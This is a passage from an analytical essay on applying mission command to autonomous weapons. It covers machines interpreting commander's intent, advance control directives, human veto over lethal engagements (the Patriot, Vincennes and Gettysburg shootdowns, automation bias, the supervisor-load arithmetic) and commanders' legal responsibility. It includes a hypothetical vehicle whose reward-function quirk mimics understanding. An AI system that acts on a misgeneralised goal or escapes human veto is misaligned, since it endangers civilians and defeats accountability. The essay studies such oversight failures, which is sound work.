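The story also depends on a good deal of communication. Hepworth and colleagues prefer command to control partly because jamming can cut an operator off, yet they stress that command requires communication. Much of it can take place before departure, but the commander approved the detour only because a message eventually arrived.

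### Bunker's assessment

To judge which parts of mission command could apply to machines, Hepworth and colleagues start from a 2020 paper by Robert Bunker, a security scholar who taught at the US Army War College. Viher's (2020) review of the paper in a Croatian military journal explains Bunker's reasons.

| Principle | Bunker: does it apply to machines? | His reason, according to Viher | Hepworth and colleagues |
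|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows from shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Machines can manage the logical side but not the moral one | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Works only for problems with a clear mathematical form | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | The same | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | The same | Yes, within bounds |
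| Risk acceptance | Yes | Software can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |

Bunker also held that competence applies to machines, a principle Hepworth and colleagues leave out of their comparison. His overall verdict was stricter than the ratings suggest. He writes in the abstract, in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control).

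In a staff college monograph from the same month, *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US Air Force major Michael (2020) calls the same seven principles "a wise approach" to employing autonomous weapons. Michael wants the principles to guide the commander who uses the weapon, and wants that commander to remain the ultimate decision-maker. Bunker asks whether the weapon itself can follow the principles, so an officer could consistently agree with both papers despite their apparently opposite conclusions.

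Hepworth and colleagues attribute their higher ratings to recent advances in AI, their review of research and lessons from the evacuation story. The advances are real, but the story can't count as evidence because its writers decided that the vehicle would interpret the order correctly. Even the undisputed rating is open to question. Software can estimate that a route carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, but accepting that risk means deciding that the purpose is worth it and being accountable for the decision afterwards. In the story, the commander accepts the risk by choosing the track.

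### What it would mean to understand intent

Britain once used a definition under which an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Enemark quotes it in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to Parliament, and points out that it would seem to cover only highly sophisticated AI of the future. He presumes the defence ministry had such systems in mind when it gave its assurance that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

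A commander needs a machine to act as a subordinate who had understood her would act, and she may not care whether it understands anything in the way a person does. One way to test this is to keep the task the same and change the purpose. In one trial, testers tell the weapon to destroy the tanks in a wood so that they can't reach a town. In the other, they tell it to destroy the same tanks so that the army's own lorries can use the only bridge. In both trials, the tanks drive onto the bridge. The first purpose favours firing at once, while the second favours waiting, because a burning tank would block the lorries' way. A weapon that does the same thing in both trials is responding only to the task.

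Another test is to compare the machine with people. Testers could describe 300 unfamiliar situations, ask the commander what she would want in each, and see how often the machine and a group of officers would choose the same. The officers are a necessary benchmark because, as Hill and Niemi argue, people given the same intent act on it differently. A high rate of agreement wouldn't be enough, because a machine that matched the commander in 98 per cent of cases would still differ in six, and six slightly slower routes are much less serious than one attack on a hospital. Even 300 trials without a serious misreading wouldn't rule out rare ones, and the enemy would look for situations that the testers had left out.

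Such tests are some way off. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that research on shared understanding measures only the human side, mostly by asking people how well they understand the machine. They write that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Without a measure or definition, even a qualified "yes" for this principle seems hard to justify.

The checks that work on people don't transfer easily to machines. A commander learns something about how a lieutenant thinks when he explains his plan, because she has known many lieutenants and seen how their explanations relate to what they do. In the evacuation story, the vehicle also confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints. But software can restate an order perfectly even when the restatement is little evidence of what it will do an hour later.

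A commander's intent is also short because much can be left unsaid. Nobody needs to tell a platoon commander not to burn down a village to deny the tanks cover. A machine's makers have to supply this background through training data and explicit limits, and what they leave out may go unnoticed. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers treat it like a loyal dog, but it follows the sergeant because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour the beacon it has the most data on. An officer who watched it for a month could easily think that it understood its role in the platoon.

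Bunker argued in 2020 that computers beat people where the rules are clear, as in chess, go and poker, but do worse on a complex modern battlefield. Handling an order in ordinary English is no longer the hard part. His point about the enemy holds up better. As Viher summarizes it, a losing opponent may try to provoke civilian casualties because the resulting anger will bring in recruits. A weapon that follows the order "destroy the tanks" without regard to why the army is fighting would help the opponent do this.

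### Authorising choices in advance

Devitt (2023) introduced the phrase to this debate in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, but meant something rather different by it. She is concerned with autonomous systems that people can't monitor continuously. Some react faster than a person can follow. Others, such as a surveillance craft that crosses the ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. In both cases, she proposes that people do their thinking beforehand and record the result in an *advance control directive*.

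Devitt models the military directive on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s, largely so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. A military directive would similarly authorise actions to be taken later, when the person responsible could not intervene. Devitt's less controversial examples include a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship. She holds that if using a weapon is justified, a directive should set out why and under what limits, but she doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

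The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists, and experts in simulation and operations. They would run the system through simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that people could follow each step. The directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. The commander who signs it would need to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand the system's main decision points and would accept ultimate responsibility for deployment.

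Devitt says less about when the authorisation lapses. A directive covers the system's behaviour for "a specified temporal period" while it is out of contact, and the system hands over its records when contact returns. She gives no rule for how long the period should be or what should end it early. A commander who can't reach the weapon can't revoke the directive, as a competent patient could, so the authorisation has to expire on its own. As with the box, the period should run from somebody's last look at the target area. A directive should also lapse before launch if the software or the rules of engagement have changed since the commander signed it. These limits would not help if governments agreed a ceasefire while the weapon was in the air.

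Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she cites extensive evidence that they don't improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations anticipate those changes. She concludes that planners should take this difficulty seriously, but suggests that machines are easier to plan for because designers can restrict what they do.

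The comparison is weaker than that in two ways. A doctor reading a patient's directive at the bedside can recognise that it was written without this illness in mind, but only the machine is there to apply Devitt's directive. The patient is also deciding about her own body, while a commander's directive can endanger other people. Devitt replies to a version of this second objection that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or allowed something wrong. That gives them a reason to be careful, but the people in the cars beside the wood still haven't agreed to the risk.

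Devitt and Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase, but Devitt's proposal is much closer to fixed instructions. The system compares what it senses with scenarios in the directive and can use only means that people have already approved. This makes it easier to predict but leaves it with the usual weakness of detailed plans. Devitt herself mentions that a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green. For the munition at the river, a good directive might forbid attacks on any tank with people standing on it, but somebody would have to think of that beforehand, and the classifier would have to recognise people on a tank.

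A directive would still improve on a bare launch order, because preparing it makes officers ask what could go wrong while they can still act on the answer. Devitt adds a condition from medicine, where misleading or insufficient information undermines a patient's consent. Likewise, a commander who signs a directive without the relevant test results hasn't really authorised what follows.

### Walker's objection

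Paddy Walker thinks both kinds of advance delegation ask too much of machines. RUSI's *War Without Oversight*, a notice for a discussion of his 2025 book, describes him as a former cavalry officer, a board member of Article 36 and a past London chair of Human Rights Watch.

Walker's doctoral thesis, *War Without Oversight* (2019), lists what designers would have to get right: the weapon's values and goals, the connection between its internal representations and the world, and the way it learns. These are so interdependent that a compromise in one affects the rest. In his book of the same title, according to Hamilton and Wood, he argues that a weapon would need to grasp the meaning of what it senses, and that designers can't achieve this without unacceptable consequences for performance, legality and risk. For example, a tank with its hatches open and its crew walking away looks much like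 a tank whose crew is about to climb in, and the difference may decide whether an attack is worth any risk to civilians.

He also argues that unsupervised weapons undermine the craft of command. In his thesis, he warns that several long-tested concepts of battlecraft may no longer be fit for purpose. New Books Network's *Paddy Walker, "War Without Oversight"* summarizes his later book as saying that armies need human oversight if they are to do more than "suffer defeats faster". The worry is plausible because officers learn partly by giving orders, seeing how subordinates interpret them and correcting the result, and they can learn very little this way from a munition that explodes on its target.

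Devitt's chapter unintentionally supports him. She expects commanders of autonomous systems to be patient, attentive to detail and happy to spend many hours in simulation, and to need less of the traditional commander's resilience under pressure. But she also cites an Australian army study which found that the commander's experience and talent most distinguish good command and control. An army that trained many officers of the first kind might lack experienced, talented commanders when the simulations turned out to be wrong. Nobody has measured this, and simulation might also give young officers more practice at hard decisions than peacetime exercises do.

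Walker therefore concludes that the law should require meaningful human control "in all violent engagements". Hamilton and Wood ask which treaty would contain the requirement, who would measure compliance and why any state would trust the others to obey. These questions are fair but apply to most arms control. Walker wants people to control when, where and how armies use weapons, against what or whom, and with what effects. A more basic difficulty is that a commander can settle nearly all of that before launch, so a state could claim to comply while sending out the munition at the river. Walker closes the gap by also asking for timely intervention. Read literally, that would forbid an artillery shell, which nobody can call back either. A workable law, like Ekelhof's threshold, would need to limit the time between a person's last look and the impact.

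Hamilton and Wood also object to Walker's description of these weapons as handing the decision to kill to a computer. They say practitioners see the weapon as carrying out the commander's decision to deploy it. The practitioners have the stronger argument when a munition has fixed instructions and is confined to a small area. But Walker's description becomes more accurate as orders leave more to software, so his objection applies much more strongly to command by intent than to the weapons most armies now use.

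### Whether a machine can hold delegated authority

When a commander delegates a task to a lieutenant, she lets him choose how to do it, and he answers to her for his choices. Software can make such choices but can't answer for them, and the law will hold people responsible instead. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to indicate what they are fit to do and how information should reach them, but insist that they don't mean to treat robots as people. Such a rank is a technical certificate that other soldiers can use to see how much the machine may do, but it doesn't give them anyone to hold accountable.

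A machine can't be punished, but this matters less where its designers can prevent the acts that armies use punishment to deter, such as firing outside a set area. It matters more in situations that nobody foresaw, where fear of punishment, like conscience, still influences soldiers. It gives them a reason to stop when an order is unclear or looks criminal, and armies expect them to refuse plainly unlawful orders. A summary by AUSA, the US Army association that published Bunker's paper, quotes him as saying that machines don't "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". A machine that carried out its commander's intent would also carry out a criminal intent, unless somebody had built in the means to refuse.

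Mutual trust may be less of an obstacle than Bunker thought, because a munition doesn't need to trust its commander as a lieutenant does. A lieutenant who doubts that his commander will support him after an honest mistake will stop using his initiative and start hiding bad news. For many tasks, the commander's trust in the machine is enough, provided that the machine has proved reliable. Michael cites a limited survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which the troops who direct air strikes considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Experience can correct a prejudice, but it can also make people comfortable with a weapon that hasn't yet been used in the conditions in which it fails.

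An army could let a weapon's software hold fire whenever something looked wrong, but never widen the area, time or kinds of target fixed in its orders. The munition at the river would then stay inside its box until 1:20 and attack only tanks of the chosen model, and it could pass over a tank with people on it or one close to civilian cars. The commander could still foresee the most it might do, but she would be less sure that it would attack at all, and some of the tanks might cross the river.

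This arrangement gives up much of what Hepworth and colleagues hope for, since the weapon couldn't follow the tanks or attack the bridging vehicle. The enemy could also exploit it by parking buses beside every tank, although an attacker who respects proportionality already faces that problem. The arrangement suits attacks that can wait or fail without disaster, but works much less well for a warship under missile attack, where the crew may die if the weapon holds fire when in doubt.

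## Whether human supervisors can intervene in time

A weapon may still attack the wrong tank even if its software can hold fire but cannot widen its orders. Armies usually answer that a human supervisor can stop it, but this protects people only if the supervisor can intervene well in the time available.

### What a veto requires

Suppose the munition at the river has a camera, a working link and an operator. At four minutes past one, it frames a tank on the operator's screen and starts a thirty-second countdown to its dive. To prevent a wrongful attack, the operator must:

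1. notice the frame, perhaps while looking at another screen;
2. understand what the picture shows, including whose soldiers are standing on the tank;
3. judge whether the attack should go ahead;
4. press the right button for the right munition.

The operator also needs the authority to intervene without asking anyone. If the four steps take 5, 10, 10 and 2 seconds, the operator has three seconds to spare. If standing orders require a call to battlegroup first, the munition will probably explode before anyone answers.

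Understanding the situation is often the hardest part of intervening, because the decisive fact may not be on the screen. For example, captured tanks carrying friendly infantry look much like enemy tanks with their own crews when seen from above in poor light. The major who captured the tanks knows they are in friendly hands, but the operator has half a minute to find that out.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

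The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, classifies them by computer and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and classification errors are more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi missiles left crews too little time to direct each step by hand. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for over 35 years, warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper.

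At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their radar display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

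The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement. They noticed the apparent threat, checked it, made a judgement and acted with full authority, but almost everything they could see supported the same mistake.

The inquiry found many causes. Programmers had given the computer very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the battery's challenge, had a fault that the cockpit instruments probably didn't show. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment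 was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. The inquiry describes this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that software was choosing targets. It also faulted the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes and the instructions for aircraft without a working transponder.

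If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A separate investigation by US Central Command emphasized the transponder more. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

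After this, some commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, Iraq, on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also plotted it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

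Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found none and homed in on the jet. If this is right, the director gave up the veto without realising it.

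Hawley's account and Central Command's summary differ on whether anyone intended to fire and whether the operators were looking at the jet at all. Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries, some of them classified, and his account explains how the system could report an object moving as fast as a missile, which the summary does not. But his account is one expert's reconstruction. Whichever account is right, a second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake.

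An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How rare the errors were

US Patriot units fired at eleven targets in that campaign, two of which were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives this as an error rate of 18 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot crews shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The two figures are compatible because real targets were rare, as with the classifier on the busy road.

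The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for these conditions, and recommended more operator control. It also blamed the electronic challenge system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and poor links between air defence units. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

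The same panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They almost certainly destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth, and none caused any damage. Planners feared chemical warheads, so a crew that paused over every track would also have run a serious risk.

Most of these problems existed before the supervisors took their posts. Hawley reports that prewar tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but developers hadn't fully fixed the fault and instructors hadn't taught crews about it. The Army board criticised training built on "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. A crew that had never seen the computer make a mistake had little reason to suspect one.

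### When people misread a correct system

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis air defence system correctly tracked a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian transponder signal, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off.

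The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded and found that the data were right. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read their screens. Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had believed a computer that was wrong, the crew of the *Vincennes* had misread one that was largely right. The power to veto an attack does not correct such a misreading, because a crew that believes a fighter is diving at it will not want to stop the attack.

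The contrast is less clear than that. Ding (2024) studies both cases, along with two others, and argues that earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk of an accident. Ding doesn't deny that people made mistakes. On the *Vincennes*, for instance, operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, which is easy in a classroom but much harder in a darkened room during a gun battle.

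Another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and the jet's crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link that ships and aircraft use to share what they detect had been down for about three hours that evening. Houthi forces responded to American strikes sooner than expected, and the Navy hurriedly sent more jets to intercept drones and missiles. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. The plan for defending against air attack hadn't reached every unit.

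The Navy's investigators called the incident, in which a missile also narrowly missed a second friendly jet, preventable. Task & Purpose reports that they thought physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand events. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and that investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up about a mistake and continuing to object until others listen. Formal authority to stop an attack does little good if a junior sailor is afraid to contradict an officer.

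### Automation bias

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People are bad at monitoring a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong. In a 2004 email to Hawley's laboratory, the general in charge of Army air defence described the conditions in which automation bias develops as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Supervisors are less likely to intervene in time when a weapon is usually right. Suppose 99 of every 100 targets it proposes are lawful and sensible. A supervisor who approves all of them without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time, and nobody reading the approval log will be able to tell that supervisor from a careful one. The supervisor is there to catch the hundredth target, but it arrives without warning, after a long run of good targets has made checking seem pointless.

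Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public who were not under attack, so the size of the effect may differ for a trained crew in combat. Still, the pattern is a reason to avoid very short courses, which might teach soldiers just enough to trust a weapon too much.

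More recent work concerns software that recommends targets to people. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a 2026 commentary from a Canadian peace research group, cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on *action bias*, the tendency to act even when waiting would be better. Both biases push a supervisor towards approving an attack that a weapon proposes. The commentary also cites reports from Gaza that some targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds, with the human only confirming that the person was male. These are press reports rather than measurements, but such a check could not detect most targeting errors.

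*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. This suggests that training and rules can reduce automation bias. But a crew can avoid trusting its computer too much and still shoot down the wrong aircraft, as happened with the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*.

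### One supervisor and many weapons

All these crews were concentrating on one system. Armies hope that one person will soon supervise dozens of weapons, but simple arithmetic shows that there is a limit to how many one person can handle.

Suppose each weapon requires a decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes 45 seconds. One weapon then takes up 7.5 per cent of the supervisor's time, and ten take up 75 per cent. Even in principle, one person could handle at most thirteen.

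Delays build up well before the number reaches thirteen, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the supervisor takes them in order, queueing theory gives an average wait of 45ρ ÷ [2(1 − ρ)] seconds before the supervisor looks at a request, where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time taken up by requests.

| Weapons | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait before the supervisor looks |
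|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 1 minute 8 seconds |
| 12 | 90% | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 13 | 97.5% | nearly 15 minutes |
| 20 | 150% | grows without limit |

With ten weapons, the average request waits longer than the Tornado's attackers had for their whole decision, even though the supervisor seems to have a quarter of the hour free. Real requests are likely to bunch more than random ones, since several weapons may reach the same column of vehicles together. If all ten send requests at once, the supervisor answers the last one after seven and a half minutes.

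An army could say its weapons are under human supervision whether they need consent for each attack or can attack unless somebody vetoes it. The two rules have different results when nobody answers a request. Suppose twenty weapons send 120 requests an hour and the supervisor can deal with 80. If the weapons need consent, the other 40 attacks don't take place, and the army may lose a battle as a result. Under the veto rule, those 40 attacks go ahead without anyone having looked at them.

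The supervisor can also make decisions faster. At 30 seconds a decision, the supervisor can just manage twenty weapons with no breaks. At 22.5 seconds, which is close to the pace reported from Gaza, the decisions take up three quarters of the supervisor's time.

The best-known field trials come from OFFSET, a programme run until 2021 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker report on the workload of one team's swarm commander during the last exercise, at a US Army urban training site. Their workload estimates, based on five components, frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions.

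The trial doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because the commander directed the swarm through group tactics and didn't approve a hundred separate attacks. It shows that one practised person can send a hundred robots to do useful work, but it is weak evidence about whether that person would notice if one of them was about to kill a civilian. It also covers only one team's commander, so it can't establish how an ordinary sergeant would do after two nights without sleep. Hepworth and colleagues regard the growing number of robots per soldier as one reason to replace close control with command. They also point out that a team leader may die, and somebody else would then have to take over the swarm mid-mission.

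### Remedies and what they cost

An army can reduce the load on a supervisor or make the supervisor better at the job. The table uses illustrative figures to show five remedies applied to the twenty weapons that together need 150 per cent of one person's time.

| Remedy | Effect on the load | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer weapons per person: two supervisors with ten each | 75% each | Twice as many trained people, who must also coordinate |
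| Approval by group: one 90-second decision for every four requests | 75% | One mistake permits four wrongful attacks |
| Better displays that cut a decision to 25 seconds | 83% | The designer decides what the supervisor sees first, and what is left out |
| Training with deliberate faults: one false request for every ten real ones | 165% if done during operations | More work, and a real error may look like a test |
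| Slower tempo: each weapon asks every 20 minutes | 75% | Fewer attacks, and some targets escape |

Approval by area delegates more to the weapon than approval by group does. The supervisor approves attacks within a defined area for a set period, such as ten minutes, and makes no decisions about individual targets. This works where the commander can be confident that the area contains only enemy vehicles, but it puts civilians at risk if they can enter the area. It also makes the supervisor's role more like that of the officer who launched the munition.

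After 2003 the US military tried several of these remedies on Patriot. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each launch. This would certainly have prevented another mistake like shooting down the Tornado. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat, though Iraq happened to fire no more missiles.

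The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator consents. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a better way to get the second look that commanders had sought by putting launchers on standby. It also prevents the problem in his account of the F/A-18, where an order to get ready became an order to fire. Hawley was mildly surprised to find that each such design change required more training, because crews had to learn when to consent.

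Training proved harder to improve than software. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school demonstrated a course built on difficult, unfamiliar cases with a Patriot unit, with good results. Units then acquired the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught. It also kept moving operators to other jobs, although becoming competent takes several years of full-time work. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley reports that crews in later tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

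Deliberate faults would address this directly, and they are the only remedy in the table that measures whether a supervisor is checking. Airports already insert images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags and count how many the screeners catch. If an army slips 50 false targets into a month of simulator sessions and an operator approves 20, it learns how often that operator misses a false target, which no approval log would show. Most of this testing belongs in the simulator, because a false target in combat takes up time that a real one may need. Madison and colleagues describe US Army exercises in which headquarters staffs already face a live opponent who is free to surprise them, and that opponent could also tamper with the weapons' reports.

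Buyers may have more influence than trainers over whether supervisors can intervene in time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Weapon Safe shows that an army can fix some problems later, but it was introduced after three deaths. Training also can't help operators who need 45 seconds to make a decision if the army has bought a weapon with a ten-second countdown.

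### The case for keeping a supervisor

Despite this record, Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own worst decision to argue that a supervisor adds more than somebody to blame. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

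Ramos thinks AI might have helped by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions. He still wants a person to make the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context as well as shapes to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open sea or in well-organised airspace.

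His story doesn't quite support his conclusion, because it is about a human error that nobody caught. It resembles the loss of the F/A-18, where several reports also agreed and were wrong. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done. That is a reason to keep a person accountable, but it isn't evidence that people judge well. A supervisor at a screen also has less to go on than a Ranger on the ridge, since the supervisor sees the same sensor image the weapon uses, often for less than a minute. He even concedes too much about the sky, since both Patriot errors happened there.

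The published record is bound to make supervision look worse than it is, because investigators study the attacks that supervisors failed to stop and seldom hold an inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire. Some successes are known, however. The *Gettysburg* tracked a third friendly aircraft that night and did not fire at it. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes rather than seconds to assess a satellite warning of five American missiles. He decided it was false, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five, which the computer didn't take into account.

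Few supervisors have both advantages, but an army can often provide them. The operator at the river could keep the munition circling for five more minutes while somebody asks the combat team whether it has people in the wood. That delay might let some tanks escape, but it would probably save the infantry standing on the captured ones. A crew facing a ballistic missile can't wait, and Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that people who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo. Requiring a person's consent therefore makes much more sense for weapons that hunt vehicles on land than for those that defend a ship or a base from missiles.

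## The commander's legal responsibility

Nobody can recall the munition at the river, so if it kills the people in the civilian cars, an inquiry will probably begin with the officer who launched it. A prosecutor could charge her over her decision to attack. Her superiors could face charges for failing to control her, the army could discipline any of them, and the state could owe compensation to the victims' families. These four routes require different proof, so an officer cleared under one may still face consequences under another.

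| Route | Who answers | What someone has to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own decision to attack | Whoever planned, ordered or launched it | A prohibited attack, with intent or knowledge (some courts also accept recklessness) | Criminal conviction |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, control over that subordinate, knowledge or reason to know, and a failure to prevent or punish | Criminal conviction |
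| Military discipline | Anyone in the armed forces | A duty, and neglect of it | Reprimand, loss of command, sometimes a court martial |
| State responsibility | The state | Conduct that counts as the state's own, and a breach of its obligations | Compensation or another remedy |

The first route depends heavily on the officer's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause them clearly excessive incidental harm. An officer who didn't want a result must at least have known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court takes to mean that it was virtually certain. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, note that recklessness, or consciously taking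 an unjustified risk, is not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept recklessness for attacks on civilians, and national courts apply their own criminal law. The United States and Russia don't belong to the ICC, so if their officers are tried, it is more likely to be at home.

Neglect is much easier to prove. Members of the American forces commit dereliction of duty if they knew or reasonably should have known of a duty and failed to perform it through intent, neglect or culpable inefficiency. After the bombing of the hospital at Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but charged nobody with a crime, because investigators concluded that those involved hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. Discipline leaves the military to judge itself, and Doctors Without Borders asked for an independent inquiry but didn't get one.

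A state can be responsible even if no officer is found guilty, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. A claimant still has to show a breach and find a court with the power to hear the case, which is often impossible. Some states pay without accepting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million on those terms to the families of Iranians killed on flight 655, and Iran dropped its case at the International Court of Justice.

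### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the river, this means the commander and probably the brigade officer who approved the weapon. Among other precautions, they must do everything feasible to verify the target. Britain and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

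The commander can use the munition's test record and a recent report on the search area to verify whether it is likely to pick targets correctly. She can't verify the individual tank, because the munition will pick it an hour after her decision. If she has neither the test record nor a recent report, she has a reason to use another weapon.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies to everyone involved in it, not only its planners. It begins only when the problem "becomes apparent". If the munition had a link, the brigade analyst who saw the cars would have to report them and the operator would have to act on the report, but without a link nobody can comply with the duty.

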